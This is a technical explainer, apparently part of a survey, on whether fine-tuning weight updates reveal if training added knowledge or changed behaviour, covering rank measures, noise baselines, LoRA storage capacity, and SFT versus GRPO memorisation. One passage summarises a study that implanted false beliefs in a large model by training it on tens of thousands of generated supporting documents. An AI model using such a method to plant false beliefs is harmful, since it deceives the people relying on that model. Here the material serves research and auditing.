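# Can Weight Changes Show Whether Fine-Tuning Added Knowledge or Changed Behavior?

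## What an update is and how its size, rank, location and linearity are measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already gone through pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, to refuse dangerous requests, to solve mathematics problems or to work in a new language. In every case the training moves the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who holds a copy from before and a copy from after can subtract one from the other. For a single weight matrix W the difference is the update:

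ΔW = W_after − W_before

The "before" copy is the base model, the checkpoint (saved copy) from which the training stage started. Researchers have looked in updates for signs of what a stage did, and especially for a way to distinguish training that taught new facts from training that changed only style and disposition. A weight signature is any measurable property of an update, such as its size, rank, location or linearity, that someone takes as a sign of what the training taught.

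### Matrices, training stages and adapters

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two kinds of weight matrix. Attention matrices move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices transform the content at each position separately. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists four attention matrices per layer, for queries, keys, values and output, and two MLP matrices. Llama-type models have three MLP matrices (gate, up and down). A small model such as Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers of seven matrices, which gives 168 separate updates, one per matrix.

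Continued pretraining continues next-token training on plain documents, usually to add a domain or a language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example prompts and answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers and rewards the good ones. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes each more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. The usual order is pretraining, then SFT, then DPO or RL, although DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

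Continued pretraining uses far more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) reports continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code and SFT on a code dataset of 73 million tokens. A larger update after continued pretraining may therefore reflect longer training rather than added knowledge.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does not. Hu and colleagues freeze W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product (the adapter) supplies the whole update:

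W_after = W + (α/r)·BA

For a matrix of d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns; α is a constant that sets the scale. B starts at zero, so the update does too. With r = 16 and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product BA cannot have a rank above r, whatever the data, so the rank of a LoRA update mainly reflects the developer's choice of r. Hu and colleagues justified the design with the hypothesis that adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", but good results with a low r show only that a low-rank update can suffice. Biderman and colleagues point out that unconstrained training may still produce a high-rank update.

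### Telling knowledge from behavior

Testing whether weight changes can distinguish added knowledge from changed behavior requires a way to tell the two apart without looking at the weights. A knowledge-adding stage enables the model to state facts that it could not state before under any tested prompt. A behavior-shaping stage changes how or whether the model responds without changing which facts it can state. Testing multiple prompts is important because a model often fails a question that it would answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

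The SLiCK test makes this concrete. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised it for short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They put each question to a pretrained model, PaLM 2-S, behind ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's single most likely answer (the greedy answer) and 16 answers drawn with some randomness, which makes 170 attempts per fact. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

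- HighlyKnown: all ten greedy answers are correct.
- MaybeKnown: some greedy answers are correct.
- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct.

In their question set, 36% of the facts were Unknown and 17% were WeaklyKnown. The WeaklyKnown group shows why a rise in quiz scores is poor evidence of new knowledge. When the model was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", but its sampled answers included the correct one, "journalist". A training stage that made the model answer "journalist" every time would raise its accuracy but, by this definition, add no fact.

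The test can misclassify facts. A fact classed as Unknown after 170 attempts might still appear on the 171st, and with 160 random draws a model could guess a common occupation by luck, which would put an unknown fact in WeaklyKnown. The test also covers only facts with short answers. Skill at multi-step mathematics fits neither definition well, and researchers still dispute whether RL on such problems creates new reasoning ability or brings out ability the model already had from pretraining.

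A single training stage can also meet both definitions. SFT answers come from human annotators or other models and can contain facts that the base model lacks, so one batch of examples may teach both an answer format and a new fact. Gekhman and colleagues used this in their experiment by holding the size of the fine-tuning set constant and varying its share of Unknown facts. Continued pretraining on medical documents, for example, likewise changes a model's style as well as its knowledge. A weight signature would have to work on such mixtures, since ordinary post-training (everything after pretraining) consists of them.

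### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The expectation that changing behavior alters the weights only a little, while adding knowledge alters them a lot, comes mainly from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should be enough if alignment is largely a matter of style. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of cases.

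That experiment measured examples and answers rather than weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) tests the further inference that if alignment adds so little, its weight update should be small, low in rank, or both.

The inference is less secure than it looks. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They add that its defenders have argued for it in three different ways, claiming that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, or that a good prompt is enough without changing the weights. As a common measure, they propose the complexity of a task given a model, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to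 the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the pretrained model is available.

One kind of program they consider contains a little training data and a loop that fine-tunes the model on it. Such a program can be short and still change every weight in the model, with full-rank updates to its matrices. So even if the hypothesis is true in their sense, and adaptation takes very little information, we can't infer the size or rank of ΔW from that.

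Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis at best an over-simplification, because scores on mathematics and multi-step questions keep rising with more fine-tuning examples and because suitable post-training helps a model take in new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough for safety and for removing toxic language but left a gap on knowledge-intensive tests. Neither objection settles whether the effects of post-training can be determined from the weights.

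### Size and location

The simplest measure is relative size, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 0.05 means that the update is 5% as large as the matrix it changed. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) reports this ratio separately for attention and MLP layers in vision and satellite-image models. Size depends strongly on the learning rate and the number of steps. In Altaf's runs on Python code, the norm of the update was 6.3 after 680 steps and 10.1 after 1,820. Two updates may therefore differ in size only because one model trained for longer on the same data.

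An update's energy is its squared norm, the sum of its squared entries. Energies add up across matrices, so the share of the update in one layer, or in all MLP matrices, is the energy there divided by the total. This share depends partly on the sizes of the matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three MLP matrices of a layer hold about 88% of the weights in its seven matrices. If every weight moved by the same amount, the MLP share of the energy would therefore be about 88%, even though the update was not concentrated in the MLP matrices.

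Another measure is update sparsity, which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define as the share of weights that are the same before and after fine-tuning. They treat two values as the same if they differ by no more than 0.00001. No fixed tolerance suits all weights in bf16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually store them, because the gap between neighboring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. With this tolerance, a weight of 0.0001 could change by a tenth of its value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead use a relative tolerance of one part in a thousand, which in effect counts a weight as unchanged only if the two stored values are identical bit for bit.

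Even an exact count of identical values can mislead, because a weight can look unchanged when its updates were too small for the number format to record. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a change below roughly 1/256 of a weight's magnitude disappears in bf16. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008, and one step at an RL learning rate of 0.000003 is typically far smaller. Many training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps accumulate until they are large enough to register in bf16, but without that copy the small steps are lost. Altaf stored weights in bf16 during a first round of runs, and 77–98% of them never changed.

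### Rank

Rank measures count the independent directions an update uses. Researchers compute them with the singular value decomposition, which *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes as a way to order a matrix's most important axes of transformation. It breaks the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called the singular value, σ. The strict rank is the number of singular values above zero. For a fully fine-tuned matrix, this nearly always equals the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, the maximum possible, so researchers use softer counts.

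Two examples show how these counts differ. Suppose one update has singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) and another has (5, 5, 5, 5). The energy is also the sum of the squared singular values, so the two updates have almost equal energies, 103 and 100. In the table, p is the share of the energy in one direction.

| Measure | Definition | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σ at or above 1% of the largest | 4 | 4 |
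| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the σ, after dividing each by their sum | 2.21 | 4 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σp² | 1.06 | 4 |
| Stable rank | energy / (largest σ)² | 1.03 | 4 |

Both updates have a threshold count of four directions, but their stable ranks are 1.03 (103/100) for the first and 4 (100/25) for the second. Both measures are correct for the first update, which extends into four directions but has 97% of its energy in one. The threshold is arbitrary, and any cutoff above 10% of the largest singular value would reduce the first update's count from four to one.

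The effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) as a version of rank that can take fractional values. They proved that it always lies between 1 and the strict rank, and that it reaches the strict rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. It is calculated from the singular values rather than their squares, so weak directions add more to it than to the participation ratio. Biderman and colleagues applied the 90% energy rank to fine-tuning updates, layer by layer. All five measures stay the same if the whole update is multiplied by a constant, so they describe only its shape, and a reader also needs its relative size.

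Some studies compute the rank of W before and after training instead of the rank of ΔW, which makes the measurement much less sensitive to the update. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW shifts each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small update barely changes the large singular values of W, whatever the training did. The singular directions of W can still rotate, and Turkoglu and colleagues measure this separately as the overlap between the 32 strongest directions before fine-tuning and the 32 strongest afterwards.

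### Why a rank needs a noise baseline

Pure noise in a matrix of 896 rows and 896 columns gives a stable rank of 224, a quarter of the maximum. An update with that stable rank is therefore no more diffuse or concentrated than noise by this measure.

The reason takes a few lines. Fill a matrix of m rows and n columns with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation s. Its energy is about mn·s², because there are mn entries and each contributes s² on average. Its largest singular value, for matrices of this size, is close to s(√m + √n). Dividing the energy by the square of that value cancels s and leaves the expected stable rank:

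mn / (√m + √n)²

A random n by n matrix has a stable rank of about n/4. For a flatter matrix, the stable rank is a larger share of the maximum. The key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B are 128 by 896, and a random matrix of that shape has a stable rank of about 67 out of a possible 128. A stable rank of 60 is therefore close to noise in a key matrix, but far below it in the square query matrix of the same layer, where noise would give about 224. An average over matrices of different shapes is hard to interpret without the same average for random matrices.

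Altaf computed a noise baseline for each rank measure from the difference between two random initializations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaged over all matrices, the baselines were 99.6% of the maximum rank for the threshold count, 93% for effective rank, 75% for the participation ratio, 72% for the 90% energy rank and 44% for stable rank. One of Altaf's SFT updates had a threshold count of 97%, which looks like noise, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than the baseline. Storing both checkpoints in bf16 also adds small random rounding errors to ΔW, and if the real update is very small, these errors may account for much of the threshold count.

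A rank below the noise baseline shows only that an update has structure. Pretrained weight matrices fall below that baseline, as does the difference between two unrelated trained models. A claim that low rank marks a particular kind of training also requires comparison with updates from other kinds of training under the same conditions.

### Two senses of linearity

Papers use "linearity" to describe either the effects of an update or the path that training took to reach it.

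An update has linear effects if multiplying it by c multiplies the change in the model's behavior by about c, and if adding two updates to the same base model produces the sum of their separate changes. This holds exactly within one matrix, because (W + cΔW)x equals Wx + c·ΔWx for any input x. It may not hold for the whole model, because the matrix's output passes through nonlinear functions and later layers. Researchers test it by setting the weights to W + cΔW for several values of c and measuring the model's behavior at each value. A small enough update will have roughly linear effects because any smooth function is nearly straight over a short distance. Linear effects may therefore reflect the update's size rather than its content.

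Linearity describes the path weights take during training, so measuring it requires a series of checkpoints. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a straight line to each weight's value over training and reports R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. RLVR is RL with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Over 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7 under RLVR, while values for SFT on the same base model centered on 0.4. A pure random walk has an R² of about 0.44 on average, so the SFT values are roughly what undirected movement would give. Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity of RL to its sparse and noisy reward, which averages out everything except the most frequent patterns. If they are right, a straight path reflects the training method and would appear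 whatever the model learned.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses a related measure. It finds the single direction that best captures how one matrix moves across all its checkpoints, then tracks the matrix's position along that direction. This position grows almost linearly with training. But the developers of a rival method, NExt, argue that movement in such a one-dimensional subspace need not be linear, and they train a predictor to follow the curve.

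Weights can also move in a straight line at an uneven speed. *PRISM* (2026) followed two models through 960 steps of RL and found that the weights moved most in the first 200 to 400 steps and then leveled off. In one model, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. R² can still be high in such a case, since a weight that covers 80% of its distance in the first 42% of training and then flattens out exponentially fits a straight line with an R² of about 0.83.

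## How much an update of a given rank can hold

A fact links one subject to one answer, while a change of style can apply to every prompt in the same way. If each link uses a separate direction in the weights, an update that taught thousands of facts should have a high rank, and one that changed only style could have a low rank. The mathematics behind this expectation relies on conditions that real training seldom meets.

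### One fact, one direction

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use this mathematics to explain why new facts interfere with old ones. They treat factual recall as an associative memory, a matrix that takes in one vector, the key, and returns another vector paired with it. The key k is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as Milan, and u is the output direction of its answer, Italy. The memory is a sum with one term per fact:

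W = Σ u kᵀ

Each term u kᵀ is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying it by an input gives a vector along u, scaled by the input's dot product with k. For a question about a subject with key k, the model scores each candidate answer y as u_yᵀWk and gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose training now teaches that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_y, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of Greece. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of y is p_y for a wrong answer and p_y − 1 for the right one. Each score depends on W through u_y kᵀ, so the gradient is the sum of these derivatives times u_y kᵀ, which comes to (ū − u_a)kᵀ. Here u_a is the direction for Greece, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by their current probabilities. A step against the gradient, with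 learning rate η, adds

ΔW = η(u_a − ū)kᵀ

This term is also a rank-one matrix. Once the model is nearly certain of Greece, ū almost equals u_a and the term is close to zero, so a fact the model already knows well adds very little to the update.

A thousand facts with unrelated keys and unrelated answers contribute a thousand different terms, and their sum can have a rank of a thousand if the matrix is large enough. Now take a disposition. Suppose that every example, whatever its key, pushes the output by the same vector c, toward a polite opening for instance. The sum is then

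ΔW = η(c k₁ᵀ + c k₂ᵀ + …) = ηc(k₁ + k₂ + …)ᵀ

which has rank one even after a million examples.

The same algebra allows many facts to share a few directions. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million invented places, each in a real country. The output of each term in the sum is a mixture of country directions, so with about 200 countries the sum can't have a rank above about 200, however many places it covers. A disposition can also require more than one direction. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests and help with the rest has to distinguish many kinds of request, and a new writing style changes word choice differently at almost every position.

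Real training differs from the derivation in other ways. Kaplan and colleagues hold the keys fixed and keep only the first-order effect of each step. Their W describes the input-output behavior of the whole network, and when they extend the account to storage across many components, each component gets its own rank-one term. In an actual weight matrix, every token position contributes an outer product to the gradient, so a 500-token demonstration of polite behavior can contribute hundreds, while a short factual question and its answer contribute perhaps twenty. Adam, the usual optimizer, then rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which in general does not preserve rank.

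### More facts than directions

Facts can share directions. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), by Nichani, Lee and Bietti, shows that shallow transformers can reach near-optimal storage capacity by combining associative memories. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) quotes their condition for a single matrix, which is that a d-by-d memory with random vectors can hold n facts as long as d² is much larger than n(log n)⁴.

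A rough calculation shows where the d² comes from. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. One stored fact disturbs the score of another by the overlap of their keys times the overlap of their answers, or about 1/d. The disturbances from n facts have random signs, so they add up to about √n/d, while the right answer's own score is about 1. Recall therefore works while n is well below d². The logarithms arise because the right answer must score higher than many wrong ones. An 896 × 896 matrix has at most 896 independent directions but about 800,000 entries, and apart from the logarithms, the number of entries limits how many facts the matrix can store.

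A very low rank does restrict what a single matrix can store. If the memory were one product b aᵀ, every key would produce a multiple of the same output b, so the memory could return only two answers, one for positive multiples and another for negative ones. A rank-1 adapter on a language model doesn't have this limit because it changes many matrices, each along its own direction, and the frozen weights and nonlinear functions between them combine the effects. Theory for a single linear matrix can't give the capacity of such an adapter, so researchers have measured it.

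### Measuring capacity in bits

Natural text is poorly suited to measuring how much an update can hold, because a model can predict a training sentence better either by storing the sentence or by becoming better at the language. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) avoids this problem by using random tokens, a method that a team led by John Morris had developed for whole models. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, each chosen independently and at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries exactly 704 bits, and knowing one sequence doesn't help predict another.

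After training, Tan and colleagues compute the codelength of each sequence, −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. This is the number of bits a compression program would need to encode the sequence using the model's predictions. The adapter's storage for a sequence is 704 bits minus the codelength, or zero if the codelength is above 704, so a codelength of 200 means the adapter has stored 504 bits. They train on sets of different sizes and take the largest total as the capacity. As a check, they also score 1,024 sequences from outside the training set, and the apparent storage stays below 0.25 bits per sequence.

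Their longest experiments used a small frozen transformer with 2.2 million parameters. The table gives the results after 256,000 training steps. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| What was trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8,750,000 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| Rank 5, MLP matrices | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
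| Rank 3, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| Rank 8, attention matrices | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

LoRA adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Earlier estimates were for whole models. Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter using synthetic datasets with a known amount of information, and Morris's team found about 3.6 bits by training models from scratch on random tokens.

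Capacity grows with rank. From rank 1 to rank 16 on the same matrices, the total information stored rose about as r^1.13, slightly faster than the number of parameters. But rank is a poor guide to capacity when adapters are on different matrices. The rank-8 attention adapter had nearly as many parameters as the rank-5 MLP adapter but stored over a third less. The gap was wider on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices held 2.27 bits per parameter and a rank-3 adapter on the attention matrices held 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because an MLP adapter changes the representation at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. They also found that the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

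Pretraining the base model did not increase how much random data an adapter could store. At first, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a randomly initialized base, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained one, because the random base could not produce confident predictions. After Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that scaled the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random base and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

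All these figures are lower bounds on capacity. Measured capacity was 14–34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, when it was still rising by 2–7% with each doubling of training time. The experiments did not include any pretrained model above 1.5 billion parameters.

### What a rank-1 adapter could hold

A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 trainable parameters. Tan and colleagues trained one on 3,200 random sequences, and after 16,000 steps it had stored 54% of their bits, or 2.22 bits per parameter:

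550,000 × 2.22 ≈ 1,220,000 bits

An eight-digit identifier, picked at random, contains about 26.4 bits. Dividing gives

1,220,000 / 26.4 ≈ 46,000 identifiers

An update of rank 1 in every matrix can hold tens of thousands of unrelated facts, so a training stage may have taught many facts even if its update has a low rank.

The figure of 46,000 identifiers is a unit conversion, since nobody trained this adapter on that many identifiers. It comes from training on 3,200 sequences, where the adapter stored only about half of each sequence on average, and half an identifier is of little use. With 1,600 sequences, it stored 93% of the bits, equivalent to about 40,000 identifiers. Longer training would raise the estimate, since the same adapter reached 2.53 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps on the 3,200 sequences. Many real facts also take fewer bits than random digits. For example, identifying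 one country out of 200 takes less than 8 bits.

Typical adapters are much larger. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and can hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data at 2 bits per parameter.

### Teaching facts through a low-rank adapter

An adapter that can store random tokens may still be unable to learn facts and recall them on request. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it did not know and 8,000 it did. The model learned 94.6% of the unknown facts with full fine-tuning and about 95% with LoRA adapters of rank 16 and rank 64, though it learned more slowly with the adapters. Capacity was not a constraint, since the unknown facts amount to 160,000 bits even at a generous 20 bits per fact, and a rank-16 adapter on this model has about 18 million parameters.

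In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which an adapter can hold no more. They trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using two datasets. PhoneBook pairs fictional names with telephone numbers, and CounterFact contains statements that contradict what the model has learned, such as that Paris is in Italy. The amount of material ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Higher-rank adapters memorized more. At each rank, performance fell as the material grew, and it fell earlier at low ranks.

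These limits are far below the ones that Tan and colleagues measured. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 20,000-token dataset can contain at most about 340,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all of the model's matrices has over 5 million parameters. Even one on only the query and value matrices has about 850,000, enough to store the whole dataset at half a bit per parameter. The adapters in this study therefore probably reached the limits of the training procedure before they reached their storage capacity. Another of its experiments supports this. A single large adapter saturated on 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook, but several small ones with the same total number of parameters kept high accuracy when each learned one part of the book and the researchers always switched on the right one.

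Back and colleagues also divided the largest amount of material that an adapter could handle by its number of parameters. This efficiency peaked at low ranks and then declined, whereas Tan and colleagues found more bits per parameter at rank 16 than at rank 1. The two results need not conflict, because with so little material, most parameters in a rank-1,024 adapter are unused and its measured efficiency is bound to be low.

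Rank can affect how quickly a model learns even when it does not limit what the model can eventually learn. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. For each belief, they had another model write 40,000 documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Their usual rank-64 adapter produced strong belief after one pass through this data. A rank-1 adapter produced much weaker belief after one pass but strong belief after ten.

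An auditor who compared the rank-64 and rank-1 versions of such a model would find that their updates are very different even though their beliefs are similar. But the experiment does not show how many facts a rank-1 update can hold, because each model was taught only one false belief, with a few paragraphs of supporting detail.

### Bits per token and bits per episode

Both an update's capacity and the amount of information in the training signal limit what a model can learn from fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, estimates how much information SFT and RL each provide.

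In SFT, every target token carries information. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it, usually around one bit per token. The 1,000 LIMA examples total 750,000 tokens, so by this estimate they would contain about 750,000 bits. That is less than the capacity of the rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and learning to generalize from the examples should take fewer bits than memorizing them.

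Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL), the common type, provides much less information than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each episode, the model samples one answer and receives a reward. The gradient is a vector that depends on the sampled answer, multiplied by a number called the advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than expected. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the gradient can carry no more information about the reward than the advantage does, which is about one bit if an answer is simply right or wrong. An episode may contain thousands of tokens, so the model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from RL than from SFT.

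In one of the company's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 samples each, which supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters and, as expected from the calculation, was enough to match full fine-tuning in RL. In SFT, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

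The SFT datasets in that comparison taught instruction following and reasoning, so they were not collections of new facts. If the low-rank adapters ran out of capacity, as Thinking Machines suggests, the cause was the volume of training text. A high rank may then also be useful for a behavior-shaping stage that trains on enough text.

The low information content of RL does not guarantee a low-rank update. The one-bit limit applies only to the information the gradient carries about the reward. The vector part of the gradient still depends on thousands of sampled tokens, and in full fine-tuning it can move the weights in many directions that have little to do with the task.

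*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an extremely small adapter. TinyLoRA takes the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix, keeps the two strongest directions, and inserts a two-by-two matrix between them. This small matrix is a weighted sum of fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the coefficients of the sum, which are shared across many of the model's matrices. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with adapters of the same two sizes.

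This update's 26 bytes are 208 bits, too few to store eight random eight-digit identifiers, so it can't have taught the model a large body of new facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge for solving the problems was already in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps toward longer answers, but they did not test this directly. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the researchers note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They tested only math tasks.

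The weights also don't show how many parameters were trained unless the auditor knows the method. Subtracting the old weights from the new would reveal a change in every adapted matrix, but would not directly show that 13 numbers determined all of these changes.

### What SFT and GRPO stored at equal rank

Most adapters can hold far more than those 26 bytes, so their capacity is a poor guide to how much they stored. Tan and colleagues also measured storage by training the same kind of rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO. For each method, they made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts.

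The first task was three-digit addition. The model solved 77% of the problems before training, and both methods raised its accuracy to about the same level, 93.5–96% for SFT and 94% for GRPO. The researchers then calculated how many bits each adapter saved in encoding the answers from its training set, and subtracted the saving on an equal number of new problems. Learning to add helps with both sets, so the difference should reflect what the adapter stored about particular examples. In case one set was easier, they also subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other addition problems.

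SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters and could hold over 4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so SFT used less than 0.005% of that capacity for example-specific information. Neither figure includes the bits that improved addition in general.

For the second task, the model had to read one field from a fictitious personnel record in the prompt. Among these records, Tan and colleagues planted secrets, which were questions about a user's code or identifier. The answers appeared only as training targets, so a model could answer only from its weights. Some secrets were two-digit codes, which contained 6.6 bits each, and others were the eight-digit identifiers, which contained 26.4 bits each.

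SFT stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit ones. For an eight-digit secret, the adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits when the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared sixteen times. GRPO stored none of the bits of any secret. It provides a training signal about an answer only when the model samples that answer, and the model never produced a correct eight-digit secret. For a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and at most ten were correct. The average codelength of these secrets fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still worse than a uniform guess among two-digit numbers.

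This result comes close to the distinction between adding knowledge and shaping behavior. Unlike the GRPO adapter, the SFT adapter had learned facts that the base model could not have known, although both answered every ordinary question about the records correctly. Both adapters had rank 4 because the researchers chose that rank.

GRPO can store answers that the model samples often. In the addition task, the model frequently produced the right sum, and each reward then reinforced the complete answer. The comparison between GRPO and SFT may not hold in other settings. Tan and colleagues used one small model, two synthetic tasks and a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, and they note that longer training or another kind of reward could lead GRPO to store more.

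### Program length

Researchers can also measure how superficial an adaptation is in bits, without counting directions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated their shortest-program measure by writing many candidate programs in Python. Some contained compressed training examples, and others contained adapter weights or a compressed prompt. They counted the size of the script and its data, but not the standard software libraries or the model.

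With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the pretrained model Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

The best scores required longer programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of instruction following. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, performance on GSM8K leveled off only at about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's own weights. After post-training, however, programs longer than 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, brought almost no further gain, and many of the high scores needed less than a kilobyte.

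Post-training thus put information into the weights that previously had to come from a much longer program. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, this information was at most about 5 million bits, which would fit into a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size at 2 bits per parameter. The developers of both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which may explain part of the drop in program length. Every program length is an upper bound, because no one can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

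Program length depends on how much information a task requires, so it should distinguish adding many new facts from a simple change of format. A program that supplies 10,000 random eight-digit identifiers needs about 264,000 bits with any model that doesn't already contain some of them. But researchers estimate program length by searching for programs and testing them on a task, rather than by calculating it from ΔW.

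Compressing ΔW can give a much larger estimate. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter with little loss of performance. For SmolLM3, that would be about 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the GSM8K training set they used is only about 30 million bits, and a program can recreate a fine-tuned model from the data and the training code. An auditor who has the training data can therefore set a much tighter limit on what a training stage stored than one who knows only the size and rank of its update.

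## Training on unknown facts: slow learning and hallucination

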